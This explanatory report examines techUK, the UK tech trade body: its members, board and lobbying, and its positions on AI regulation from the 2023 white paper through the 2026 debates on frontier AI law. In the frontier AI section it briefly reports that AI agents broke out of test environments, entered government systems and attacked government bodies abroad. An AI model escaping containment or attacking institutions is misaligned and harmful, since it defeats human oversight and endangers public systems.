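# techUK and the UK tech industry's voice on AI regulation

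## What techUK is, whom it represents and how it takes positions

techUK is the main trade association of the technology industry in the United Kingdom. A trade association is a body that the companies in one industry pay for, so that it can represent them to government and provide services they share, such as briefings, conferences and introductions to public-sector buyers. techUK has about 1,100 member companies and roughly 100 staff. Since 2022 it has argued about the regulation of artificial intelligence in consultation responses, before parliamentary committees and in meetings with ministers, usually in the name of the technology sector as a whole. How far it can do so depends on who its members are, who runs it and how it settles on a position.

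### From Intellect to techUK

techUK was called Intellect until November 2013. According to a profile by the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge University, Julian David became its director general in March 2012 and led the change to techUK the following year. He had spent 28 years at IBM, finishing as vice president for public-sector business in the UK, Ireland and South Africa. He is still chief executive. Antony Walker, now his deputy, joined in July 2012 from the Broadband Stakeholder Group, an advisory body on broadband policy, and took a lead role in techUK's launch. techUK's *Articles of Association* (2021) record that it is a private company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders to pay dividends to and its members are liable for a fixed sum if it fails.

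The relaunch gave techUK a wider remit and a plan to help create 500,000 jobs by 2020. Computer Weekly's *TechUK CEO Julian David on 10 years of change in UK IT*, an interview from late 2023, reported that membership had grown from more than 800 companies in 2013 to more than 1,000 a decade later. The staff has grown faster, from 60 in the Cambridge profile, when techUK had some 850 members, to the 104 people now listed on techUK's *Our Team*.

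Computer Weekly judged that access to ministers was perhaps techUK's biggest achievement of the decade. Cabinet ministers consult techUK on policy, and David received one of the few invitations to the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. techUK uses this access to promote the industry's interests. David said the industry had not wanted Brexit, so techUK tried to preserve whatever was good for the industry, and it did not have "a broader mandate than that". Its submissions on AI can therefore be well informed and still argue the industry's side.

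### The members

Over 65% of the members are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), according to techUK's *Become a member*. The rest are large enterprises, many of them multinationals, and affiliates: law firms, management consultancies, accountants and other businesses with an interest in technology. All pay membership fees. techUK also sells event sponsorship, and tickets to non-members.

techUK's board has no directors from the companies that build the most capable AI models or from the cloud firms that supply their computing power, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The directors it lists work for telecoms, defence and aerospace companies (BT, BAE Systems, Airbus), software and hardware suppliers (Adobe, Salesforce, SAP, HP, Intel, Samsung), consultancies and IT services firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and Atos, Visa, the London Stock Exchange Group, and a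 good number of small British companies. But a company doesn't need a board seat to belong to techUK or to take part in the working groups where positions form. techUK's online member directory is a better guide to who belongs.

### The board and the staff

Under techUK's governance rules, the board can have up to 36 directors. The board selects up to 24, techUK's members elect up to ten, and the chief executive and finance director hold the other two seats. The chair is techUK's president, currently Sheila Flavell, chief operating officer of the IT services firm FDM Group.

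In March 2026, techUK (2026) invited nominations for four of its elected seats. Only employees of SME members could stand, meaning companies with a global turnover of no more than £54 million and no more than 250 employees worldwide. Every member company could cast up to four votes in the ballot that techUK (2026) opened in April, so the largest multinational had as many votes as the smallest candidate's firm, a startup with one employee and no revenue. The names with the most votes went to a nominations committee and then to the existing board for approval, before the annual general meeting ratified them in July.

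Eight new directors joined the board on 1 July for three-year terms (techUK, 2026). Three had stood in the SME ballot: Nicola Hayes of Platform Markets Group, an events company with seven employees, Guthrie Holliday of the consultancy BetterGov, and Anthony Levy of Circularity First, which advises on sustainable IT. The fourth elected seat probably went to Georgina O'Toole of the analyst firm TechMarketView, a director since 2019 who also stood and remains on the board. The other five new directors came from Adobe, Deloitte, HP, the London Stock Exchange Group and the software company Sage. These companies are far too big for the SME ballot, so the board must have selected the five directors itself.

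About two thirds of techUK's members are SMEs, while at most ten of the 36 seats are reserved for them. Among the candidates, Holliday wanted smaller firms to have real influence over policy and procurement, and Levy wrote that staying "equally relevant to its largest members" and to small ones is a continuing challenge for techUK.

The board matters less for AI policy than its size suggests. It meets four times a year for two hours to hear how the business is doing and give its opinion on priorities. That is too little time to argue over the wording of consultation responses, so the staff do that work. Walker has overall responsibility for policy. Sue Daley, director of technology and innovation, leads the programmes on AI, cloud computing and data. Kir Nuthi, who came from an advocacy group for startups, is head of AI and data policy. Tess Buckley runs the work on AI assurance (testing,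 auditing and documentation meant to show that an AI system does what its supplier says), and Usman Ikhlaq runs the work on helping companies adopt AI.

### How techUK makes and delivers a position

techUK forms most of its positions after a government department publishes proposals and invites written answers by a deadline, as ministers did in July 2022 with a call for views on how to regulate AI. It gathers its members' opinions through standing groups, which are listed on its *AI & Data* page. The Digital Regulation Working Group brings members together with regulators and policymakers on AI, privacy and online safety, and a separate group covers data protection. The Public Policy Group, made up of senior lobbyists and policy staff from member companies, tries to establish a consensus across the industry. Staff then draft the response, and techUK submits it.

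In its membership brochure, techUK says its members lead the committees and working groups and "set the agenda for our work". No doubt they do, but not all of them can do so equally. A multinational employs people whose whole job is to sit in such meetings, while the managing director of a firm with twenty staff has to take the afternoon off from running it. techUK also seeks consensus, and a draft that must satisfy a thousand companies will tend towards wording that none of the important ones would refuse to sign.

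techUK uses other evidence besides its members' opinions. Its *The Industrial Strategy* (2026), an assessment of the government's plan for the technology sector after one year, combines government announcements and feedback from members with polling by the research firm Public First.

Besides responding to consultations, techUK writes to ministers, and its staff give evidence to select committees, which are groups of MPs, peers or both that examine policy and make recommendations the government need not accept. Walker, for example, has given evidence on AI and copyright. Staff also sit on government advisory bodies. David belongs to the Digital Economy Council and the trade department's Strategic Trade Advisory Group, and Daley belongs to the Smart Data Council and the Bank of England's AI Consortium. techUK also has personal ties to government and Parliament. Dan Johnston, head of public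 affairs, spent seven years advising Meg Hillier, who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee. Kata Escott, the director from Airbus, helped to set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI, before she left the civil service. Jay Chinnadorai, techUK's vice president of operations, is also a Crown Representative at the Cabinet Office, a part-time role in managing the government's dealings with its suppliers. These links let techUK make its case before a consultation opens and again after it closes, though they do not prove that it gets what it asks for.

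Its most public channel is the Digital Ethics Summit, a one-day conference first held in 2017 and most recently scheduled for 2 December 2026. Members attend free, other businesses pay £170 plus VAT, and public servants, charities, students and academics can apply for free places. The 2026 programme included speakers with no reason to favour the industry, among them Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at Oxford. In its announcement, *Digital Ethics Summit 2026*, techUK lists the Ada Lovelace Institute (an independent research body) and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, among the institutions it had called for. Others were also calling for them, and the order of events doesn't show whose calls had an effect.

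techUK's work on digital sovereignty, the question of how far a country should control the technology it depends on, is a recent example of the whole procedure. techUK held internal discussions with members in late 2025, then hosted DSIT officials for an hour-long lunch discussion on 20 January 2026. The invitation, *Members only roundtable discussion with DSIT on digital sovereignty*, promised members a chance to test ideas and help shape the department's thinking. Officials heard from companies at an early stage, at a meeting that campaigners and academics could not attend. techUK published a report on 8 September. MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026) summarises its main proposal, which is to judge sovereignty by who controls a system, regardless of the supplier's nationality. techUK published a second report two days later, on cooperation between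 the UK and the EU, and a third in November with economic modelling. No formal consultation had set this timetable, which shows that techUK can also raise a subject early and keep returning to it.

### Whom techUK speaks for

techUK's members do not all want the same things from AI policy, and liability is one example. If a bank assesses loans with an outside developer's model and the model discriminates, the developer would want the bank to be liable, since the bank chose how to use the model and could have tested it for discrimination. The bank would want the developer to be liable, since only the developer knows how it trained the model. techUK represents both companies that deploy AI and companies that supply it, and its stated priority is a fair division of liability and responsibility along the supply chain. Both groups can support that as long as the fair division is left undefined.

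Sovereignty divided the industry more visibly in autumn 2026. On 28 September technology executives published an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. They asked for at least £20 billion over five years for sovereign AI, meaning computing power, data centres, networks and models under British control. They also wanted a government plan within 90 days, a ten-year strategy with cross-party support and a fast route for public bodies to buy sovereign AI. The British AI company Cosine coordinated the letter. Koopman (2026), in *'Resilience or reliance'*, named senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria among the signatories, and Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, added PA Consulting.

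Neither report mentions techUK as a signatory, though neither gives the full list. BT did take part, and its director of policy, Alex Towers, sits on techUK's board. Earlier, in June, Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) had announced a coalition to design a British frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) that would not depend on foreign infrastructure. BT, BAE Systems and the London Stock Exchange Group all contributed to it, and all three have directors on techUK's board.

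A month after the letter, a rival trade body made a similar appeal. UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, urged the chancellor, John Healey, to fund a national strategy for sovereign AI in his Budget. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, warned that Britain could otherwise become a "vassal state" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). The Treasury had just announced more than £600 million for AI, but Flagg complained that nothing joined the separate schemes together. He has also stated his members' commercial interest quite openly. In City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*, he accepted that the UK need not build everything at home, and asked that public procurement not lock British AI firms out or let overseas giants crowd them out.

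techUK would find it awkward to adopt that complaint, since its board includes executives from the British arms of several large overseas companies. It has also urged the EU not to treat nationality as a test of trust, so asking the UK government to do so would be inconsistent. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would reserve the highest tiers of its sovereignty scheme for providers with European owners. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) estimates that excluding the UK would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years, a figure that supports techUK's own argument. British suppliers of any size have reason to want the European market open, so this is an easier cause for a mixed membership to support than a preference for British firms at home.

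Executives from the American company HPE, Italy's Leonardo, Spain's Telefónica and France's Sopra Steria all signed the September letter, so the divide is not simply between multinationals and British firms. A £20 billion programme would need suppliers, and these companies may hope to be among them. TechUK's definition of sovereignty does not rule out public spending on British models, so BT can support both campaigns without contradicting itself. But some techUK members went through Cosine, rather than techUK, to ask the government for a specific sum of money on a specific date.

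## techUK's response to the AI white paper: regulation through existing regulators

### The white paper's design

On 29 March 2023, the government published its AI white paper, which proposed leaving AI to the regulators that already oversee each field, an approach known as sector-led regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) would supervise a bank's use of AI as it does the rest of the bank's business, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would continue to enforce data protection law. The government planned no single AI regulator and, at first, no new Act of Parliament.

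Every regulator would interpret the same five principles and apply them within its own remit:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

A central government unit would coordinate the regulators and monitor risks across sectors. According to techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), a summary published the same day as the white paper, ministers promised to give regulators initial guidance within six months and the first central support after twelve. Ministers would then decide whether a government unit or an independent body should do the work.

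The principles had no statutory force, so a regulator could disregard them without breaking any law. In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that the government anticipated a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles, and urged the government to put the legislation to Parliament in the next session. Such a duty would require regulators to consider the principles, but would not dictate their decisions or give them new powers over companies.

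### What techUK asked for

techUK had been asking for something similar for a year. The earliest full statement of its position is techUK's *Governance for an AI future* (2022), a short paper that came out in March 2022, while officials were preparing the white paper. It contains four requests.

techUK wanted the government to sort AI systems into tiers of risk, with clear criteria based on how severe and how likely a harm was. A company that used AI to plan its deliveries or set its prices would have little to report, and the heaviest requirements would fall on the riskiest uses. techUK also wanted the government to say who was responsible at each stage of a system's life, from planning and procurement to daily use. Developers, it argued, cannot guarantee that customers will use a product as intended, and developers of general-purpose systems cannot even predict the uses.

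Third, the paper asked for a market in AI assurance, with consistent baseline requirements and, where necessary, outside auditors. It proposed compulsory assessment only for high-risk systems, at the stages where someone could reasonably deal with the risk. Finally, techUK asked ministers not to duplicate or contradict existing regulation. Financial regulators' rules, equality law and data protection law already applied to AI, and confusing paperwork would burden small companies most.

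In July 2022 ministers published a policy paper with six draft principles and no plan for a central AI regulator. In techUK's *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022), Sue Daley welcomed the policy paper and asked ministers to finish the white paper quickly, since companies were already adapting to other countries' proposals. techUK (2022) submitted its formal response in the last week of September.

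In its response, techUK asked the government to map the whole regulatory framework, marking the overlaps and, most importantly, the gaps. Katherine Holden, then techUK's head of data analytics, AI and digital identity, explained the request to the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023. She said small companies faced a mass of overlapping guidance, regulation and standards that they had no staff to interpret.

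Holden also gave the MPs four priorities for the white paper: regulators with enough capacity, formal structures to coordinate them, an effective assurance market, and compatibility with other countries' rules. Of these, only assurance had also been a separate item on the March 2022 list. Ministers had by then chosen to rely on existing regulators, which probably explains why techUK was now focusing on whether those regulators could do the job. When the white paper appeared, Daley supported its approach and said the government must now prioritise regulators' capacity, expertise and coordination.

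Two months later, with the consultation still open, techUK thought some things could not wait for it. techUK's *Five urgent actions needed on AI by UK Government* (2023) asked ministers to:

1. sort the public debate on AI into immediate, medium-term and long-term priorities;
2. commit Treasury money at once, so that government and regulators could act quickly;
3. clarify the roles of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the AI Council and the new Foundation Model Taskforce, three bodies whose future or remit was uncertain;
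4. teach regulators how to turn AI principles into practice, with help from experts in AI ethics;
5. create an international AI taskforce and seek to convene a global summit on AI ethics, governance and regulation.

The request to the Treasury was the most pressing of these, but techUK put no figure on it.

techUK's response to the white paper consultation went into the staffing of the central function. It listed the skills the unit would need, among them auditing, risk management, privacy, security, law and AI ethics, along with practical experience of putting AI systems to work. The response carried some weight with other business groups. The Confederation of British Industry, which represents companies in every sector, referred ministers to it in the CBI's *AI regulation* for a more detailed answer to the questions on legal responsibility.

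### The case Holden made to the Lords

Holden made the argument at greatest length on 17 October 2023, at a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on large language models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). It starts from the claim that an AI system's risk depends on its use. At the same hearing, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, gave the example of a model that poses different risks when it writes poetry than when it recommends medical treatment. A sector regulator knows how companies in its field use AI and which rules already bind them, so it is well placed to see where those rules fall short. Holden concluded that regulation should be settled at the sector level.

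She also defended the approach on grounds of speed and flexibility. Existing regulators can begin without a new Act, and in January she had told MPs that "we can start tomorrow". General principles can also outlast a particular technology. EU legislators had to rework the AI Act when generative AI arrived during negotiations. Holden had also criticised the Act's static list of high-risk uses because someone would have to keep updating it.

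Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, thought it contradictory to criticise the EU while asking for international alignment. Holden replied that the EU's approach was different and that she was not completely against it. But Butler had a point, because many techUK members sell in the EU, and Holden had just explained that the AI Act would cover any system whose outputs are used there, wherever the supplier is based. Companies that must meet the EU's rules anyway gain less from flexible British ones.

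Holden conceded to the Lords that some of the UK's more than 95 regulators had not thought about AI at all, although the FCA, the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) were well advanced. She said the approach would fail unless regulators had the capacity for it, which would require more money. Regulators might also define "high risk" differently, causing considerable confusion, so she wanted the central function to produce a common framework. This was close to techUK's 2022 request for risk tiers, which nobody had yet met.

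She was more confident about regulators' powers. techUK's members thought that many regulators already had enough power to oversee large language models, and she cited the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot. She accepted that some regulators might need more, but wanted a central review of the risks before anyone decided. For general-purpose models, which pass through several companies before they reach a user, the central function would look across the supply chain and work out which regulator should handle a problem, which assumes that some regulator has authority over it.

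### Requests and outcomes

The government responded to the consultation in February 2024 with DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The table compares four of techUK's requests with the white paper and the government's response.

| techUK's request | White paper, March 2023 | Government response, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Build on existing regulation without duplicating it (March 2022) | Existing regulators to apply five principles, with no AI regulator and no new statute at first | Kept the design and issued guidance on the principles |
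| Map the rules and find the gaps (September 2022) | Central function to address gaps | Gap analysis promised |
| Give regulators capacity and money (January and May 2023) | New work for regulators; techUK was still asking for the money in October | £10 million for regulators' AI capabilities |
| Make the central function independent of ministers (October 2023) | In government at first, with an independent body as a later option | Set up inside government |

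The £10 million was small compared with what Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended to the Lords. He had told them that regulators in fields such as aviation, food and finance have budgets of tens of millions of pounds a year, and that ministers should plan for AI on that scale. Holden agreed that this seemed to be "the ballpark". Ministers asked nearly 15 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. If those regulators had shared the £10 million equally, each would have received about £700,000. techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* welcomed the money and asked how the government would allocate it. Julian David also listed "identifying the gaps in our regulatory system" among the next steps. techUK had asked for the map about 16 months earlier.

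The evidence that techUK influenced the government's approach is mixed. Its first paper came out four months before the government's July 2022 proposals, and Holden told MPs that techUK had met officials "many times". But in their 2021 National AI Strategy, which techUK quoted approvingly in that first paper, ministers had already promised a regime that supported innovators. They had also ruled out a central regulator before techUK sent in its September response.

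Many other organisations wanted the same things. UK Finance, which represents more than 300 financial firms, responded with *AI Whitepaper* (2023), which supported the sectoral approach and a central function to coordinate it. The CBI asked for well-resourced regulators, but it had drawn on techUK's views, so its position was not wholly independent. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the FCA, ICO, CMA and Ofcom work together, welcomed the emphasis on coordination and technical knowledge in its July response (DRCF, 2023). The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had also called for the gap analysis. The consultation received more than 400 responses, so techUK's contribution to any of these outcomes is impossible to isolate.

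The independence of the central function is a better test, because ministers had not already chosen it. Holden said techUK's members wanted a body that reported almost directly to Parliament and could survive an election and a change of minister. She accepted that a statutory footing would cost money and parliamentary time. Birtwistle saw few disadvantages, and Ostmann said regulators interviewed by the Turing Institute had strongly favoured independence. Ministers kept the function inside government anyway. Business was divided, since the CBI had advised against a statutory footing and wanted the coordinating body in or near the Cabinet Office.

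### The objection: gaps and missing powers

Academics at Bristol University's Centre for Global Law and Innovation thought the design was wrong. Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, argued that so little legislation would leave regulators unable to enforce the principles effectively. They also thought the white paper offered no way to close the gap in regulators' digital skills. They expected more fragmentation, although ministers had presented the principles as an improvement on a "complex patchwork of legal requirements". That seems plausible, since dozens of regulators would each interpret words like "fairness". Even the CBI, which liked the principles, warned that fairness already had a legal meaning for personal data.

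Birtwistle told the Lords that the UK has no regulator for recruitment or employment, so no specific body would apply the principles to an employer that sifts job applications with AI. The same was true of benefits and tax administration. Equality and data protection law would still apply, as techUK had said in 2022, but that is less than the white paper promised. Regulators' powers also differ. According to Ostmann, only some can write their own rules, and some must go to court before they can enforce anything.

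General-purpose models make the difficulty worse. Suppose a bank builds its customer-service chatbot on ChatGPT, an example close to one of Ostmann's. The FCA can hold the bank responsible for what the chatbot tells customers. But to check the system properly, the bank needs to know how OpenAI developed the model, and the FCA's authority often won't extend to OpenAI. The ICO and the CMA can take action against OpenAI, but only over matters such as personal data and competition. If the model gives unreliable answers because of how OpenAI trained it, there may be no regulator with the power to make OpenAI correct it for everyone.

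techUK's answer to such criticism was better coordination, more funding and AI assurance. Coordination would help where two regulators each assume that the other is dealing with a risk, and money would help where a regulator lacks expertise. Neither gives a regulator authority over a company outside its remit. Holden's proposal to review the risks before adding powers was reasonable as a way of avoiding bad law, but it left those gaps open in the meantime. Birtwistle thought delay had a cost of its own, because regulating a technology becomes much harder once the economy depends on it.

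AI assurance comes closest to filling the gap. If the developer in the example had its model tested by an independent auditor against a recognised standard, the bank could rely on the result and the FCA could inspect it. Ostmann thought a good system of standards and certification would take a lot of the burden off regulators. techUK has kept working on assurance. Its *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) listed the maturing of assurance and the government's Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap among the year's main developments. In June 2026, techUK announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it would lead the industry advisory group of a new assurance consortium. It also reported that investors were requiring evidence of assurance, insurers were taking it into account, and buyers were beginning to write AI governance into contracts.

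Commercial pressure can therefore achieve some of what a statute would, but it works best for the parties to a contract. An insurer will ask about the losses it might have to cover, and a bank can refuse to buy an untested model. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system has no contract with the developer and no say in what the employer tests. techUK's own 2022 paper envisaged compulsory assessment for high-risk systems, which would require new legislation where no existing regulator has the power to impose it.

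### Regulation for growth, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 techUK was arguing for regulatory reform mainly on the grounds of economic growth. Its *Evolving Digital Regulation for Growth and Innovation* (May 2025) covers digital regulation as a whole, with AI as one of several sectors. techUK and Public First had polled 250 senior decision makers in the technology industry, who regarded the regulatory burden as one of the biggest barriers to growth. David said that pro-growth regulation "isn't about deregulation; it's about doing regulation differently".

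The ten recommendations, which BusinessCloud lists in full, partly support him. techUK still wanted well-resourced regulators with enough expertise to investigate companies, and new rules that followed international standards where appropriate. It also asked the government to specify what supporting growth means for regulators, and each regulator to publish growth commitments with measurable targets.

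In 2022 techUK wanted the mapping exercise mainly to find gaps that undermined public trust in AI. In 2025 it instead proposed one map to show where companies needed more sandboxes (schemes for testing products under a regulator's supervision). A second, the Regulatory Initiatives Grid, would set out regulators' plans for the next 24 months so that companies could see where those plans overlapped. Both would be useful to business, but neither is meant to find people whom the rules fail to protect.

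techUK has also leaned on a large figure for the cost of regulation. In the 2025 report it cited a government estimate that compliance could cost businesses as much as 3–4% of GDP, or around £70 billion a year. On its current policy page, techUK's *Digital Regulation*, this has become "over £70 billion a year", next to a finding that 45% of technology companies have considered moving investment overseas. The estimate is for regulation across the whole economy, so AI rules can account for only a part of it, and it leaves out whatever the regulation achieves.

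In October 2025 techUK (2025) said ministers had committed to enacting most of the report's recommendations, and techUK's *Our Impact in 2025* lists clarity on how regulators should consider growth among the year's achievements. Here too, techUK's influence is hard to establish, since the prime minister had already announced a plan to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25% by 2029.

In March 2026 techUK called for simpler regulation of new technologies, citing another Public First survey of 275 technology and 256 other business decision makers (Bezalel, *New polling for TechUK*, 2026). Simpler rules and more AI training were among their top four requests, behind lower business taxes and cheaper energy (MLex, *UK businesses want simpler tech regulation, more AI training, tech group says*, 2026). In the same research, techUK found that 80% of the technology businesses supported making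 growth the government's priority, but only 16% thought the government had done so. The survey is decent evidence of what managers want, but it cannot show which rules are too complicated or whether simplifying them would weaken anyone's protection.

techUK wanted wider use of AI from the start. Its 2022 paper cited a poll in which only 35% of people in Britain trusted a company that used AI as much as one that did not, and it presented good governance as the way to gain their trust. techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026) describes the government's deliberate shift "from ambition to adoption" in June 2026, with the goal of making the UK the fastest adopter in the G7.

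David took up the subject in November 2026 in "Closing the gap between inventing well and absorbing badly", an essay for the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book*. The editors introduce it as a study of how innovation spreads from the technological frontier into the wider economy. The problem in its title is how slowly the country puts AI to use, whereas techUK's most urgent complaint in 2023 had been that regulators were short of money and expertise. In the same collection, the MPs Chi Onwurah and Allison Gardner wrote about regulation, Onwurah on regulators' capacity to enforce the rules and Gardner in favour of assurance and auditing. techUK had not dropped the older questions either, and it chose whether the UK has the right institutions and governance structures as a theme for its Digital Ethics Summit that December.

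## techUK on frontier AI: the AI Safety Summit and proposals for binding law

### One model in every sector

Frontier models do not fit sector-led regulation because they do not belong to any one sector. A hospital, an electricity company and a bank can all use the same model, while the laboratory that trained it may answer to none of their regulators.

Some of the dangers fall outside every sector. Someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack, for example, is not a regulated business. A model can also do damage before it has any customers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no regulator can recall it.

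Ministers accepted in February 2024 that general-purpose models needed separate treatment. When techUK reported the decision, it described these models as "the least understood, and most exposed to regulatory gaps". An international summit devoted to them had already taken place.

### The Bletchley Park summit

The government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its subject, the risks of frontier AI, was narrower than that of the summit techUK had asked for in May. techUK helped to prepare the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the preparatory discussions, names six partners: techUK, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution.

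techUK and DSIT arranged a two-hour roundtable for 17 October, at which techUK's members could tell officials what a good outcome would look like. Demand was so high that techUK stopped taking names. In techUK's *Call for case studies ahead of the Global AI Safety Summit!*, it also asked for examples of industry "effectively managing and addressing potential risks", and promised to pass the best ones to officials. A request in those terms would bring in successes and few failures. techUK evidently wanted more international cooperation, and wanted governments to know that companies were already dealing with the risks.

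Julian David attended the summit and discussed it afterwards in an interview with Katherine Holden, which techUK published on its page *AI Safety Summit*. techUK's written verdict was favourable. In techUK's *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), it listed the main results:

- Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for an international effort to understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI.
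- Governments and leading developers agreed a plan to test models before and after release.
- The UK turned its temporary taskforce on frontier models into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

techUK thought ministers would be happy with this, but added that "the proof will be in how these initial agreements and forums develop".

Two weeks later techUK was more impatient. In *Beyond the AI Safety Summit*, Holden (2023) applauded the government for taking the lead but urged it to return to what she called the "Here and Now" issues. Before the end of the year she wanted a timetable for carrying out the white paper, along with the money for regulators and the central function that techUK had already requested. For 2024 she wanted help for the many British businesses that could not yet use AI. She thought talks about existential risk should continue, but not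 at the expense of problems that people and companies already had.

Critics outside the industry also thought the summit neglected present harms. The TUC, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in which more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity". According to nen.press, the signatories complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, one of the few academics who attended, wrote that the narrow focus on existential risk had initially lowered her expectations.

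Others suspected the developers' motives. Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Yann LeCun was hardly a neutral critic, since he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which competed with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He accused the heads of all three of "massive corporate lobbying" and feared that a handful of companies would end up controlling most of the market (IT Pro's *Can the UK's AI Safety Summit succeed?*).

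techUK shared the critics' concern about present problems but drew a different conclusion from it. The civil society groups objected that the people affected had too little say. Holden wanted clear rules so that companies would invest and the public would trust the technology. She did not address the charge that companies had too much influence, and it would have been an awkward one for techUK to take up, since its members had just been offered a meeting with officials to discuss the summit's outcome. Officials did hear from academics and charities as well, and ministers attended most of the 24 preparatory events. Some participants at those events warned that complicated rules would favour the technology giants over startups. The government's summary does not attribute opinions to organisations, so nobody can tell which of them were techUK's.

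### Voluntary testing and a promised law

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so the plan to test models before release relied on developers' consent. techUK has supported the institute from the start and built a programme around it. techUK (2024) told its members that understanding AISI's work would be "essential" for many British technology companies. On its programme page, *AI Safety and Security* (2024), techUK offers to help companies work with AISI and to represent British industry in international discussions. In May 2024 more than 50 senior people from member companies met the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, ahead of the next summit in Seoul. techUK does not appear to have taken a public position on whether AISI's tests should be compulsory.

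techUK's early statements on binding rules were cautious. In February 2024 the government said it would explore targeted, binding measures for frontier AI, such as transparency requirements and testing before release, and promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year. techUK reported this without supporting or opposing it. In his comment, David welcomed a "pro-innovation and pro-safety approach" but did not mention the possible new duties. Sue Daley (2024) went a little further in *The UK's strategy for AI regulation and responsible development*, writing that AI technologies "may also require additional layers of regulation and oversight in the future". She did not say what those layers should contain or which companies they should apply to.

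Labour was more definite, promising in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, the new government announced in the July King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the list of bills included none on AI. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, still treated the speech as a break with the Conservatives, who had planned no binding measures in the short term.

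techUK had expected a narrow bill on frontier models. In techUK's *The first King's Speech of the new Government sets economic growth*, it described the bill's absence as notable and predicted further consultation. David did not oppose legislation. He asked for "close collaboration with industry" while ministers drafted new laws on AI and employment, and for "the right balance between new laws and promoting the economic growth" that the government wanted. This was acceptance on conditions, but the conditions were so general that a strict bill and a weak one could both have claimed to meet them.

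Ministers had been expected to introduce an AI bill in March 2025, but by October they had delayed it until at least the next King's Speech, and its scope had grown to include copyright, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025). A parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* that the department had not even opened the consultation it had promised more than a year earlier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile" (Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*).

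techUK does not appear to have either criticised or welcomed the delay. In December 2025 Antony Walker reviewed the year at its Digital Ethics Summit, and techUK's summary of his remarks credits AISI with having "maintained critical evaluation work on frontier models" despite political headwinds. When the next King's Speech also left out a frontier AI bill, techUK (2026) analysed the rest of the programme, from late payments to clean water, and did not comment on the omission. Walker praised the "focus on pro-growth regulation".

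### The proposals of 2026

Pressure for a law grew in the summer and autumn of 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) attributes this partly to reports that agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly.

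Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. The amendment would give the government emergency powers to shut down data centres and dangerous AI systems when national security is at risk. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, quotes his aim of stopping a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure".

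A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a select committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI Act and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), focused more on discrimination, privacy and redress than on catastrophe. The committee recommended banning the most dangerous uses and regulating others according to risk, with strong sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on systems that infer people's emotions and due diligence duties for both developers and the companies that deploy their models.

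techUK's earlier arguments had relied on a central function to coordinate regulators, but the committee found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. techUK had also asked for a fair division of liability without defining one. The committee thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to less powerful customers, and wanted responsibility to fall on whoever was best able to prevent the harm.

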